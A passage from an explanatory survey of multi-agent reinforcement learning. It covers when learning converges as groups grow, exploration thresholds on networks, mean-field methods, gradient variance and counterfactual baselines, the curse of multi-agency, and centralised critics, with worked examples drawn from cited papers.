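The formula compares two opposing effects. If all the other players' strategies fluctuate slightly, the effects on one player's payoffs add up like independent random errors, so their total grows in proportion to √(p − 1). Forgetting damps the fluctuations in proportion to α/β. The remaining factor, √e, arises because players favour some actions over others, which makes payoffs more sensitive to changes in strategy.

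The same calculation gives the players' strategies at the threshold. The last column of the table shows how far a typical action's probability is from its value under uniformly random play.

| Players | Lowest α/β at which learning settles | Typical deviation from random play at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 131 per cent |
| 5 | 3.3 | 53 per cent |
| 101 | 16.5 | 10 per cent |

In a game with 101 players and 50 actions each, for example, learning settles only if every player picks most actions between about 1.8 and 2.2 per cent of the time, which means the players hardly act on what they have learned.

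The last column is a better guide than the middle one because the thresholds depend on how the payoffs are scaled. Sanders and colleagues scale the payoffs so that the differences between actions, averaged over the others' random play, stay equally large as players are added. If single payoffs kept the same spread instead, averaging over more players would shrink those differences, and with four actions the threshold would fall from 0.82 for two players to 0.21 for five. The deviations from random play would be the same under either scaling, so larger groups would still have to play closer to random.

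The effect of crossing the threshold depends on Γ. When payoffs are negatively correlated, the players' strategies usually become chaotic, and a player may ignore an action for a long time and then use it often. Two players whose payoffs sum to zero settle with any memory loss above zero, but with three or more players, chaos appears over a range of low α/β. When payoffs are positively correlated, learning mostly settles, but where it settles depends on where it starts. Adding players also widens the region where this happens. For a team with shared rewards, the main risk is therefore settling on a poor joint action, as in the climbing game.

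Sanders and colleagues also ran simulations, but only of small games, because the number of payoffs grows rapidly with the number of players. A game in which p players each have n actions has p × nᵖ payoffs, or 100 billion for ten players with ten actions. They tested two, three, four and five players with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively, which kept each game to around 5,000 payoffs. For each setting, they started from 500 random sets of strategies and followed the learning for up to 500,000 steps. As players were added, learning failed to settle over a wider range of memory loss, as the theory predicts.

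The calculated threshold fit well for two players with 50 actions but less well for five players with four. In the five-player games, learning sometimes settled where the theory predicts it would not. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to the small number of actions, since the fit in two-player games improved as they added actions. They could not run the same check with five players. The finding for large groups therefore rests on a calculation for games with infinitely many actions, and it may overstate how hard it is for learning to settle when a hundred agents each choose between four.

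Other learning rules and other kinds of game can reverse the trend. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies players who all switch at once to their best reply. In a potential game, such as one where everyone shares one reward, a single function of the joint action rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. With two players and enough actions, play quickly starts alternating between two joint actions. In the earlier matching game, for example, if one agent plays A and the other B, both switch and mismatch again. In simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly.

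Whether play settles also depends on the order of moves. According to the review in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), players who take turns in random order and always switch to their best reply become almost certain to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists, as the number of players grows. Two players who alternate rarely reach one in games with many actions.

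### When each player has few neighbours

In the games of Sanders and colleagues, every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. In many real systems, it depends on only a few of them, as with the actuators and traffic signals described earlier. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) models this with a network in which each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs.

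The agents use a form of Q-learning. Each keeps a running average, Q, of each action's payoff and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the exploration rate. T can exceed 1 because it is not the probability of a random move. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, an agent picks the better one 92 per cent of the time at T = 0.4, 64 per cent at T = 1.8 and 51 per cent at T = 19.8. If the learning steps are small, these agents follow the same equation as those of Sanders and colleagues, with T in place of α/β.

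Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, proved that if all links carry the same two-player game, learning converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point whenever every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ × ρ.

The quantity δ measures how much neighbours' interests coincide. If table A holds one neighbour's payoffs and table B the other's, δ is the spectral norm of A + Bᵀ, the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. It is zero when one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss, because the two tables then cancel.

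The network's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. It measures how strongly the network can amplify a disturbance. Suppose every agent has the same number of neighbours, starts with the number 1, and repeatedly replaces its number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers then grow by a factor of ρ per round. ρ is 2 in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and N − 1 in a complete network of N agents, where everyone is linked to everyone else.

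The Sato game is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for draws, which Leonte and colleagues set to 0.5 for one player and −0.3 for the other. The win and loss payoffs cancel in A + Bᵀ, leaving only 0.5 − 0.3 on the diagonal, so δ = 0.2. The table shows the exploration rate that guarantees convergence in this game. In a star network, one central agent is linked to all the others.

| Network | Spectral radius | Rate for 10 agents | Rate for 100 agents |
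|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | N − 1 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Star | √(N − 1) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier version of the condition with a factor of ½, which would halve all these rates. In both versions, the guarantee for a ring does not depend on its size. Both proofs compare two forces. Exploration pulls every agent towards random play with strength T, while the agents' reactions to each other can push them away with strength at most δ × ρ, or half that in the earlier version. If the pull is stronger, there is only one equilibrium and learning always moves towards it.

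The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may well settle at lower rates. In the two-player matching game, where each agent earns 1 for a match, δ is 2 and ρ is 1, so the 2025 condition requires T > 2. But the agents' choices are consistent with each other at a probability p of playing A that solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/T)),

and for any T of 0.5 or more, the only solution is p = 0.5. Below 0.5 the agents still settle, either both mostly on A or both mostly on B. Failing the condition in this game means at worst that there are several places to settle.

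Leonte and colleagues tested their theory on random networks in which each pair of agents was linked with a fixed probability. They ran 50 simulations per setting and looked for the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 converged. In the Sato game with a link probability of 0.05, learning converged at rates below 2.0 even with more than 150 agents. With a link probability of 0.75, it could fail to converge with as few as 25. Agents in the smaller group had more neighbours, about 18 on average compared with about seven in the sparse network of 150. The pattern also held in a game whose payoffs differed from link to link, which the proof does not cover. In networks with several communities, sparsely connected communities settled at lower exploration rates than dense ones, so giving each community its own rate could reduce exploration overall.

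These experiments isolate drift because the agents learn from expected payoffs, which removes cross-agent noise. The games also have no changing state, only repeated rounds. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports a similar threshold for games with states. A resting point is stable if the exploration rate exceeds the speed at which small deviations grow. As agents give more weight to future rewards, learning can go from regular cycles to chaos.

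### What high exploration costs

An exploring agent keeps choosing actions it has learned are worse. The resting point of the learning process is therefore a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent favors actions with higher payoffs but still plays partly at random. This becomes a Nash equilibrium only as the exploration rate T approaches zero. Hussain and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by always picking its best action instead. For an agent with two actions whose values differ by 1, the gain is 0.08 at T = 0.4, 0.36 at T = 1.8 and 0.49 at T = 19.8. It would be 0.5 for an agent that chose at random.

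This drawback is not visible in the Sato game, because its equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often, which is also what agents do when they explore so much that they ignore their payoffs. Convergence in this game therefore shows that drift has died out, but the agents end up playing as they would at random. In a game like the climbing game, where most joint actions are bad, agents that settled on near-random play would do badly.

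In a dense network, however, a high rate does not always stop an agent from favouring the better action, because its rewards add up over its neighbours. Suppose an agent has 99 neighbours and one action earns 1 more than the other against each of them. That action is worth 99 more in total, and at T = 19.8 the agent picks it 99 per cent of the time. A high rate has more effect when the differences across neighbours nearly cancel. If the action is better by 1 against 50 neighbours and worse by 1 against 49, its total advantage is only 1, and the agent's choice is nearly random.

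Hussain and colleagues describe a procedure for lowering exploration once learning has settled. Starting from exploration rates that satisfy their condition, a central coordinator repeatedly lowers the rate of the agent that could gain most by deviating. It stops when learning no longer converges and keeps the last stable result. In 500 random games on a ring of 15 agents, this brought the agents closer to an ordinary equilibrium. However, the procedure needs a coordinator that can monitor all the agents, which fully independent learners do not have.

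### Crowds in which no single agent matters much

In a complete network, the required exploration rate grows because each agent's rewards are summed over more neighbours. If each agent instead receives the average over its neighbours, each link counts for less as the group grows. With averaging, δ × ρ in the Sato game is 0.2 for a complete network of any size. Mean-field learning builds on this dilution. It assumes that only the overall behaviour of the crowd affects an agent, and that each agent contributes about 1/N of that behaviour.

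*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to Q-learning. Each agent learns the value of its own action given the average action of its neighbours. If an agent has 100 neighbours that each choose A or B, their choices have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations but only 101 possible averages.

In the matching game, a large crowd removes most of the cross-agent noise and any single agent's influence, but not the drift that occurs when everyone changes together. Suppose that each agent's reward is the share of the other agents that picked the same letter, and that everyone plays A with probability 0.8. With 100 partners, the reward for playing A varies only a tenth as much as with one. Averaging over 100 rounds with one partner would reduce the noise equally, but would take longer. If one of the 100 partners switches letters, the reward changes by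 only 0.01. But if they all change their policies together, the expected reward changes as much as it would with a single partner.

This still makes the problem easier, because a crowd that follows a known policy is predictable. An agent can treat the crowd's distribution as part of its environment and look for the best policy against it. Mean-field games model agents that each pursue their own reward, and an equilibrium is a policy that is a best reply to the crowd that results when everyone follows it. Mean-field control models a cooperative population, where the aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward. Huang, Yardim and He (2023) showed in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that the amount of data needed to learn either solution need not depend on the number of agents, if the crowd's effects are smooth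 and the learner's set of candidate models includes the true one.

The approach relies on strong assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as applying to large populations of identical, anonymous agents that interact through aggregate quantities. Large groups of commuters or small traders roughly fit this description, but a surgical team does not, and neither do agents on a task where one agent's mistake spoils the result for everyone.

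The theory also assumes an infinitely large crowd, so a real one deviates from it. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. Under its smoothness conditions, the gap between a policy's return in the real system and in the idealised one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the crowd. Quadrupling the crowd therefore halves the gap. Shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a storm that closes a road, do not average out however large the crowd is, so the crowd's path is itself random.

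Without smoothness, small deviations can grow quickly. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) gives an example in which an infinite crowd keeps returning to an even split between two places. In a crowd of N agents, chance makes one side larger by a fraction of around 1/√N. The game's rules then multiply the expected imbalance by about five every two steps, and soon all the agents are on one side. Even with a million agents, an initial imbalance of around 0.1 per cent becomes large after eight to ten steps. The infinite-crowd solution is therefore reliable only if the task is short or the crowd's behaviour has a sufficiently smooth effect on what happens next.

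Learning may fail to settle in a large population even when each agent has negligible influence. In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more agents choose it. For example, if commuters choosing between two roads all respond to yesterday's traffic jam by taking the other road, the jam moves to that road. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved, in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, that a large and diverse population can learn chaotically in such games even when its members' interests are closely aligned, and that this makes everyone worse off. The population's behaviour averaged over time still converges.

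## Why does a larger group need more data?

The experiments of Leonte and colleagues had no cross-agent noise because every agent learned from its expected payoffs. Ordinary learners only observe the results of sampled actions, so larger groups need more data even if no agent's policy ever changes. The other agents' random choices add noise to the reward that each agent learns from, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the group. Depending on how the agents' actions combine to produce the reward, the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of agents, double with every added agent, or fall somewhere in between.

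### Many agents, one reward

Suppose that each agent in a team chooses to work or rest, and that everyone receives a reward equal to the number of agents who worked. Working always adds 1 to the reward. But each agent observes only the total, so it faces the credit assignment problem of working out how much it contributed. If an agent has 100 partners who each work with probability 0.5, the partners' total has a standard deviation of 5, which is much larger than the agent's own contribution of at most 1.

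In policy gradient learning, the variance of an agent's gradient estimate can grow with the size of the team. If every agent works with probability 0.5, an agent's estimate from one play is the team's reward minus the average reward, multiplied by 2 if the agent worked and by −2 if it rested. The estimate is correct on average, with a mean of 1, but its variance is N − 1 for a team of N agents.

| Agents | Variance of one estimate | Chance that one estimate has the right sign | Plays needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
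|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 75 per cent | 8 |
| 11 | 10 | 62 per cent | 40 |
| 101 | 100 | 54 per cent | 400 |

No agent's policy changes in this example, so averaging over more plays is enough. In real training, the partners also learn. Larger groups need longer averages, which are slower to reflect changes in the partners' policies.

### When one agent can spoil the reward

In the work-or-rest team, each agent's contribution counts whatever the others do, so the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents. If everyone has to agree, it can grow exponentially. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, analysed a game in which N agents each pick 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive a reward of 1 only if they all agree. They state that the probability of a gradient estimate from one play pointing in the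 right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5 to the power N.

The proof uses a slightly different game, in which the agents are rewarded only if they all pick 1. In the original game, the incentives to pick 0 and to pick 1 cancel out at the start, so the true gradient is zero and no direction is right. In the revised game, if any agent picks 0, every agent's gradient estimate is 0 because the reward is 0. All the agents pick 1 with probability 0.5^N, and every agent's estimate then points in the right direction.

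Ten agents succeed about once in 1,024 plays, and 20 agents about once in a million. A batch of 1,000 plays has a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one success with ten agents, but only a 0.1 per cent chance with 20. The gradient estimates never point the wrong way, but almost all of them are 0 and contain no information. Because of these zeros, the variance of the estimates falls as agents are added. The gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation of one estimate, though, so the ratio of the two falls from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

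Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", and its result depends on the starting point. If each agent already picks 1 nine times in ten, ten agents succeed in 35 per cent of plays. The example also differs from the credit assignment problem in the work-or-rest team, because every agent gets the right amount of credit once a reward arrives. The difficulty is finding the first reward, and until the agents do, no method of dividing up the credit can help.

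### What a critic can remove

Lowe and colleagues suggest that a centralised critic makes gradients less noisy because it takes the other agents' actions into account. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found that such a critic can also make them noisier. They compared estimates of an agent's policy gradient that use an individual critic with estimates that use a joint critic. An individual critic gives the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the others might do. A joint critic gives the value of the joint action that the agents took.

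In the work-or-rest team, suppose 60 of an agent's 100 partners happen to work while the agent rests. A joint critic correctly values this joint action at 60, well above the average of 50.5, so the update makes the agent more likely to rest. An individual critic values resting at 50, slightly below the average, so the update makes the agent more likely to work.

Kuba and colleagues proved that the joint critic's extra variance is at most

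(N − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor. ε is the most that any agent's action can differ in value from that agent's average action, with the others' actions held fixed. B is the greatest possible length of the vector ∇ log π(a | s), which measures how strongly one sampled action can change the agent's policy. In the work-or-rest team, ε is 0.5, B is 2 and the game lasts one step, so the limit is N − 1. This is exactly the variance in the table above. In other games the extra variance may be far below the limit, for example if most agents barely affect each other.

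The two papers are compatible because Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics are exact. In practice, agents learn their critics from data. An individual critic is harder to learn because the other agents add noise and drift to its training. A joint critic avoids much of this noise during training but makes the policy updates noisier.

A counterfactual baseline can remove most of that noise. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as part of a method called COMA. It is the average value of the joint action over the agent's own possible choices, with the other agents' actions held as they were:

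baseline = Σ πᵢ(a) · Q(s, a, the others' actual actions).

When 60 partners work, the joint action is worth 61 if the agent works and 60 if it rests, so the baseline is 60.5. Working scores 0.5 and resting scores −0.5, however many partners work, so every play gives a gradient estimate of exactly 1, with no noise. Kuba and colleagues proved that, in general, the baseline removes the factor N − 1 from the limit, leaving (εB)² / (1 − γ²), with ε now measured for that agent alone.

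This can still be large if one agent's action matters a great deal, for example if it can undo all its partners' mistakes. Some of the noise also comes from the agent's own exploration, and Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises it. In their example, an agent chooses between three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Given what the other agents did, the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. The counterfactual baseline is the probability-weighted average of these values, 11.7. The optimal baseline, 43.7, gives more weight to actions that would change the policy more, which here are the two rare ones. Using it instead lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673.

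Adding an approximate version of this baseline to multi-agent PPO cut the standard deviation of the gradient's size by two-thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only about a tenth on a simulated running robot whose joints were divided among six agents. No baseline can remove all the noise from other agents, because the direction in which an agent should change its policy can depend on what the others happen to do.

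### Measuring the noise

Kuba and colleagues' theorem sets only an upper limit. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how quickly the noise grows in a one-step congestion game. Each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources. All agents receive the same penalty, the sum over the resources of the squared load divided by the capacity. They gave the agents fixed random policies, so there was no drift. They then drew 4,000 joint actions and compared each gradient estimate with the exact gradient, which can be calculated in this game.

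The variance of the gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The larger group would have to average over about 640 times as many plays to get the same error. That is more than twice the 300-fold increase in the number of agents, possibly because each agent's number of options also rose from five to 1,500.

Yang and Liu list the counterfactual baseline among the methods whose noise still grows with N. This conflicts with Kuba and colleagues' second theorem, which holds whenever the critic is exact. In the congestion game, an exact counterfactual baseline would give each agent a signal that depends only on the loads of the resources it might choose, and the noise in that signal would not keep growing with N. Yang and Liu did not test COMA. They may still be right in practice, because a learned critic is trained on the same noisy shared rewards and its errors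 may grow with the group. Kuba and colleagues note that earlier experiments with COMA found high variance.

### Borrowing a signal from a model of the system

Yang and Liu's remedy, descent-guided policy gradient, adds a second learning signal that does not come from the shared reward. It relies on a mathematical model of a well-run system, which engineers often already have. In a data centre, for example, queueing theory suggests spreading work across servers in proportion to their capacity. The model provides a reference state to compare with the actual state, but it does not specify what any individual agent should do.

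Suppose that two servers have 32 and 96 processor cores, and that the jobs running on them need 64 cores in total. The reference state puts 16 cores' worth of work on the small server and 48 on the large one. If the actual loads are 30 and 34, the small server is 14 above its reference and the large one 14 below. An agent that has just sent a four-core job to the small server receives a guidance signal of 14 × 4 = 56, which discourages the choice. For the large server, the signal would be −56. In general, the signal is

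guidance signal = (actual state − reference state) · (effect of the agent's action on the state),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. An agent's job affects only one server, so the choices of agents using other servers add no noise to its signal. In the congestion game, the variance of the guidance estimate levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents upwards.

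The method adds the two gradients together, with a weight of α on the guidance and 1 − α on the ordinary gradient. Yang and Liu proved that with the best choice of α, the variance of the combined gradient stays bounded however large the group is. But the best α approaches 1 as the group grows, so in large systems the agents learn almost entirely from the engineers' model. With any fixed α below 1, the noise from the ordinary gradient grows with the group. The researchers used α = 0.9 for groups of 100 or more. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, this would leave a variance of 0.1² × 5,700 = 57 from the ordinary gradient and only about 1.6 from the guidance, which together are about a hundredth of the variance without guidance.

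The method also requires that the reference does not depend on the agents' policies and that moving towards it improves the true objective. If the second condition holds, the combined gradient is zero at the same policies as the ordinary gradient, so guidance does not change where learning can settle. If the reference is misleading, a weight of 0.9 could pull the agents towards the wrong target. For the data centre, Yang and Liu proved that moving towards the reference makes the load more balanced. It is an additional assumption that this also improves the full objective, which includes delay and energy use.

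In a data-centre simulation, N agents sent incoming jobs to N servers. With two agents, multi-agent PPO, independent PPO and the guided method did about equally well. As the number of agents grew, the guided method increasingly outperformed the other two, even though the PPO methods trained for 2.5 times as many episodes.

| Agents | Guided method | Multi-agent PPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
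| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

Multi-agent PPO did no better than independent PPO with ten agents. This fits the theory, because multi-agent PPO's critic estimates the value of the state, not of the joint action, so it cannot subtract the effect of the other agents' choices. However, noise may not have caused the whole gap. Adding agents also gave each one more servers to choose from and more information to process. The guided method also received expert knowledge that the others lacked, although this made little difference with two agents.

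The guided method also trained 1,500 agents, and its reward came within 10 per cent of the final value in fewer than ten episodes on average. On the final test with ten agents, it scored −13.19, compared with −12.15 for Best-Fit, a simple rule for a central dispatcher that monitors every server, and −50.82 for random choices. The guided method overtook Best-Fit at 200 agents and was slightly ahead at 1,500, with −10.41 against −10.66. Its advantage over a well-designed rule is therefore small, but its agents can act without a central dispatcher once trained. Yang and Liu obtained similar results for power stations, using a standard cost-minimising schedule as the reference. They acknowledge that a system without such a model needs some other source of guidance.

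### The number of joint actions

An agent that records everyone's actions faces less noise, but it has to learn about joint actions, which far outnumber individual actions. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 possible joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625.

| Agents | Joint actions | Individual actions, all agents together | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
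| 5 | 3,125 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 | 5 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 | 5 |

A million samples would cover at most about a tenth of the ten-agent group's joint actions in a single state. A neural network does not need a separate entry for each joint action, but it has to estimate the value of most of them from the few in its training data.

Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of multi-agency. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a straightforward method for a game that agents can sample in a simulator. The learner tries every joint action in every state equally often, estimates the game's transition rule from the results, and then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is

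S × H⁴ × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²,

where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in the game and Aᵢ is agent i's number of actions. Here ε is the tolerated error, meaning the most that any agent could still gain by deviating from the result.

### Learning without the full table

Q-FTRL, an algorithm from *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022), replaces the product of the action counts with their sum:

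S × H⁴ × (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / ε².

For ten agents with five actions each, Q-FTRL needs about 195,000 times fewer samples than the straightforward method. In a game with one state and one step and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formulas give about 977 million samples for the straightforward method and 5,000 for Q-FTRL.

The savings come from adaptive sampling. In each round, Q-FTRL tries each agent's actions once in every state, drawing the other agents' actions from their current policies. It then updates its estimates of each agent's actions and makes the better actions more likely. With ten agents and five actions each, a round needs only 50 samples per state and step. The algorithm never has to learn about joint actions that the agents have no reason to play. It also adds a bonus to estimates based on little data, so that it does not dismiss an action too early.

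Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, had already avoided the product without needing a simulator that can start from any state. Their agents simply play the game, and each one learns independently. An agent keeps an estimate only of the value of each state, V(s), which it updates after every step:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) + bonus ].

The agent chooses its actions with a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for each state and step. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds. It guarantees low regret, meaning that over many rounds the learner earns almost as much on average as it would have by always choosing the single best option. This guarantee covers the worst case, so it still holds when the other agents change their policies.

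In V-learning, all agents learn from the same episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows with the largest number of actions that any one agent has, rather than with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each need as many episodes as two such agents. Q-FTRL draws separate samples for each agent, so its data needs grow with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions. But V-learning needs more data for long games. Its upper bound is S × H⁵ × A / ε² episodes of H steps each, where A is the largest number of actions, so the number of steps grows with H⁶, compared with H⁴ for Q-FTRL.

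### The equilibrium these methods reach

Suppose that agents have played many rounds of a one-step game, each with an average regret of at most ε. A coordinator then picks one of those rounds at random and tells each agent to repeat the action it took in that round. By the definition of regret, an agent that ignored the coordinator and always played the same action would gain at most ε. The coordinator's plan is therefore approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing in advance to its own policy and ignoring the coordinator. V-learning and Q-FTRL extend this idea to games with many steps.

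Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, because a coordinator can link the agents' choices. In the earlier matching game, the coordinator can toss one coin and tell both agents to play A or both to play B. The agents may never settle on a fixed policy, because the result is a mixture of the policies they used throughout training.

The condition is weak enough that a plan can meet it while regularly telling agents to play a useless action. Suppose the matching game has a third letter, C, which always earns 0, while A and B each earn 0.1 against C. A coordinator tells both agents to play A 40 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 20 per cent. Each agent earns 0.8 on average. An agent that ignored the plan and always played A would earn only 0.42, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, which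 also requires that an agent can't gain by deviating after it receives its instruction. An agent told to play C could earn 0.1 by playing A. V-learning can also find correlated equilibria, but the limit on the data it needs then grows with the square of the number of actions.

Even an ordinary equilibrium can be a poor result for a team, as in the climbing game. Suppose that ten agents, each with five actions, share a reward of 1 for a single secret combination of actions and 0 for all others. Finding the combination by trial and error takes about 4.9 million attempts on average, even if the agents never repeat one. But any combination with at least two wrong actions is an equilibrium, because no agent can change the reward by switching actions alone. An algorithm can find one almost immediately and satisfy its guarantee while the team earns nothing. Algorithms that break the curse of multi-agency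 avoid the exponential search by aiming for an outcome that no agent can improve alone, rather than the best outcome.

### What remains hard

Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, however much data is available. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) cites results showing that learning one can also take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents. V-learning and Q-FTRL find approximate Nash equilibria without this growth in two-player competitive games. Other algorithms do so in Markov potential games, which extend the potential games described earlier to several states.

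For coarse correlated equilibria, V-learning shows that data needs do not have to grow with the number of agents, but nobody knows the smallest amount of data that is enough. Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

S × H⁴ × (largest number of actions) / ε²

samples. For ten agents with five actions each, Q-FTRL's limit is ten times higher. V-learning's limit depends on the number of actions in the same way as this minimum, but is higher by a factor of H². Chen and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can reach the minimum.

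These results all assume a limited number of states, which the agents can fully observe. In a game with too many states to list, an agent has to generalise from the states it has visited. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning to this case by giving each agent its own simplified model of the game. The models leave out the joint actions, so the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The paper's algorithms also produce policies that depend only on the current state, whereas V-learning's policies can depend on the history of play.

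The simplified models rely on strong assumptions. In the linear version that Gai and Shi use, each agent has a known list of d features describing its own action and the state. Its expected reward and the probabilities of the next state must be linear functions of these features, whatever policies the other agents follow. Gai and Shi also allow the real game to differ somewhat from the one the agents trained on, and they look for policies that do well in the worst case. With a simulator, their algorithm needs at most about H⁹ × d³ / ε⁴ samples, where H is the length of the game and ε is the tolerated error. This limit does not depend directly on the number of agents or states, but halving ε multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 for Q-FTRL, and doubling H multiplies it by 512, compared with 16.

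## How can training cope with other learners that keep changing?

The other agents keep changing their policies while an agent learns, and collecting more data reduces noise but doesn't stop these changes. To address this drift, researchers have added information about the other agents to the learning signal, had agents take turns learning, kept policy changes small, and had agents predict how the others will learn. Most of these methods also affect noise or give agents information they lacked, so a better score doesn't prove that drift was the problem. A direct test would be to train an agent with partners that act randomly but never learn, and check whether the method's advantage disappears. Most of the studies below compare complete methods instead.

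### Giving the critic everyone's actions

Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG, a method in which each agent has a critic that receives the observations and actions of all agents. When the joint observations change from x to x′, agent i's critic moves its estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) towards the target

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ),

where a′ⱼ is the action that a recent copy of agent j's policy would take in x′.

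Storing everyone's actions with each step largely solves the replay problem, because the stored step stays correct when their policies change. Only the next actions a′ depend on current policies, and the method recomputes them each time it replays the step. The target still moves when the policies change, but the agent doesn't need many new plays to find out.

The method needs the other agents' policies during training. If those policies are unavailable, an agent can estimate them by fitting a model to the others' observed actions. For competitive games, Lowe and colleagues also give each agent several policies and pick one at random for each episode, so its opponents can't adapt too closely to any single one.

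QMIX, a method for teams with a shared reward, gives each agent its own action values. As Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, a mixing network combines these into a value for the joint action, and the mixture is monotonic, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The team can therefore find the joint action with the highest estimated value by letting each agent pick its own best action. But a monotonic mixture cannot represent the climbing game, because it has to rank the row player's actions the same way whatever the column player does. In that game, the row player does better with a than with b if the column player plays a (11 against −30), but better with b if the column player plays b (7 against −30).

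A critic that is given every agent's actions has steadier targets, but this doesn't necessarily make the agents' policies learn more steadily. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that once the critics are accurate, joint and individual critics give the same policy gradient on average. An individual critic averages over the other agents' actions, whereas with a joint critic this averaging happens across many policy updates.

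They illustrate the difference between joint and individual critics with a game in which two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. Suppose the partner picks milk half the time. A joint critic learns the four values after a few plays, but then scores cereal as 3 in some updates and 0 in others, depending on the partner's choice. An individual critic takes longer to learn because its rewards for cereal jump between 3 and 0. After it settles on the average of 1.5, it uses that value in every update for cereal.

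If the partner starts picking milk nine times in ten, cereal becomes worth 2.7. The joint critic's table is still correct, but the individual critic's estimate stays too low until it has averaged over enough new plays. The joint critic is less biased when partners change their behavior, but it passes more noise to the policy.

Lyu and colleagues found that the two kinds of critic performed similarly in most of their test environments, but joint critics were less stable in several. In a task where two agents should listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors, agents with a joint critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the start. When agents had to catch a moving target together, joint critics fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which gave the other agents more possible positions. In the climbing game, both kinds of critic led the agents to the reward of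 5, although the joint critic had learned that (a, a) was worth 11. A single controller that chose both actions got the reward of 11.

A joint critic based only on the true state can also bias the policy gradient if agents observe only part of that state, as Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the tiger task, the state is the same before and after the agents listen, so such a critic can't account for the value of the information they gain. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. On most of the popular benchmarks they tested, the choice of critic made no significant difference, partly because little is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks.

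These results give little support to the idea that joint critics help mainly by removing drift. If that were their main benefit, agents with joint critics should do better in most tasks where several agents learn, but in the earlier benchmark they helped most where agents could observe little of their surroundings. Joint critics also need more computation as the group grows. In MADDPG, each of N critics takes input from N agents, so the total input grows with N². Multi-agent PPO and QMIX don't keep a full critic for every agent, but their shared networks still have to process information about the whole group.

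### Learning in turn

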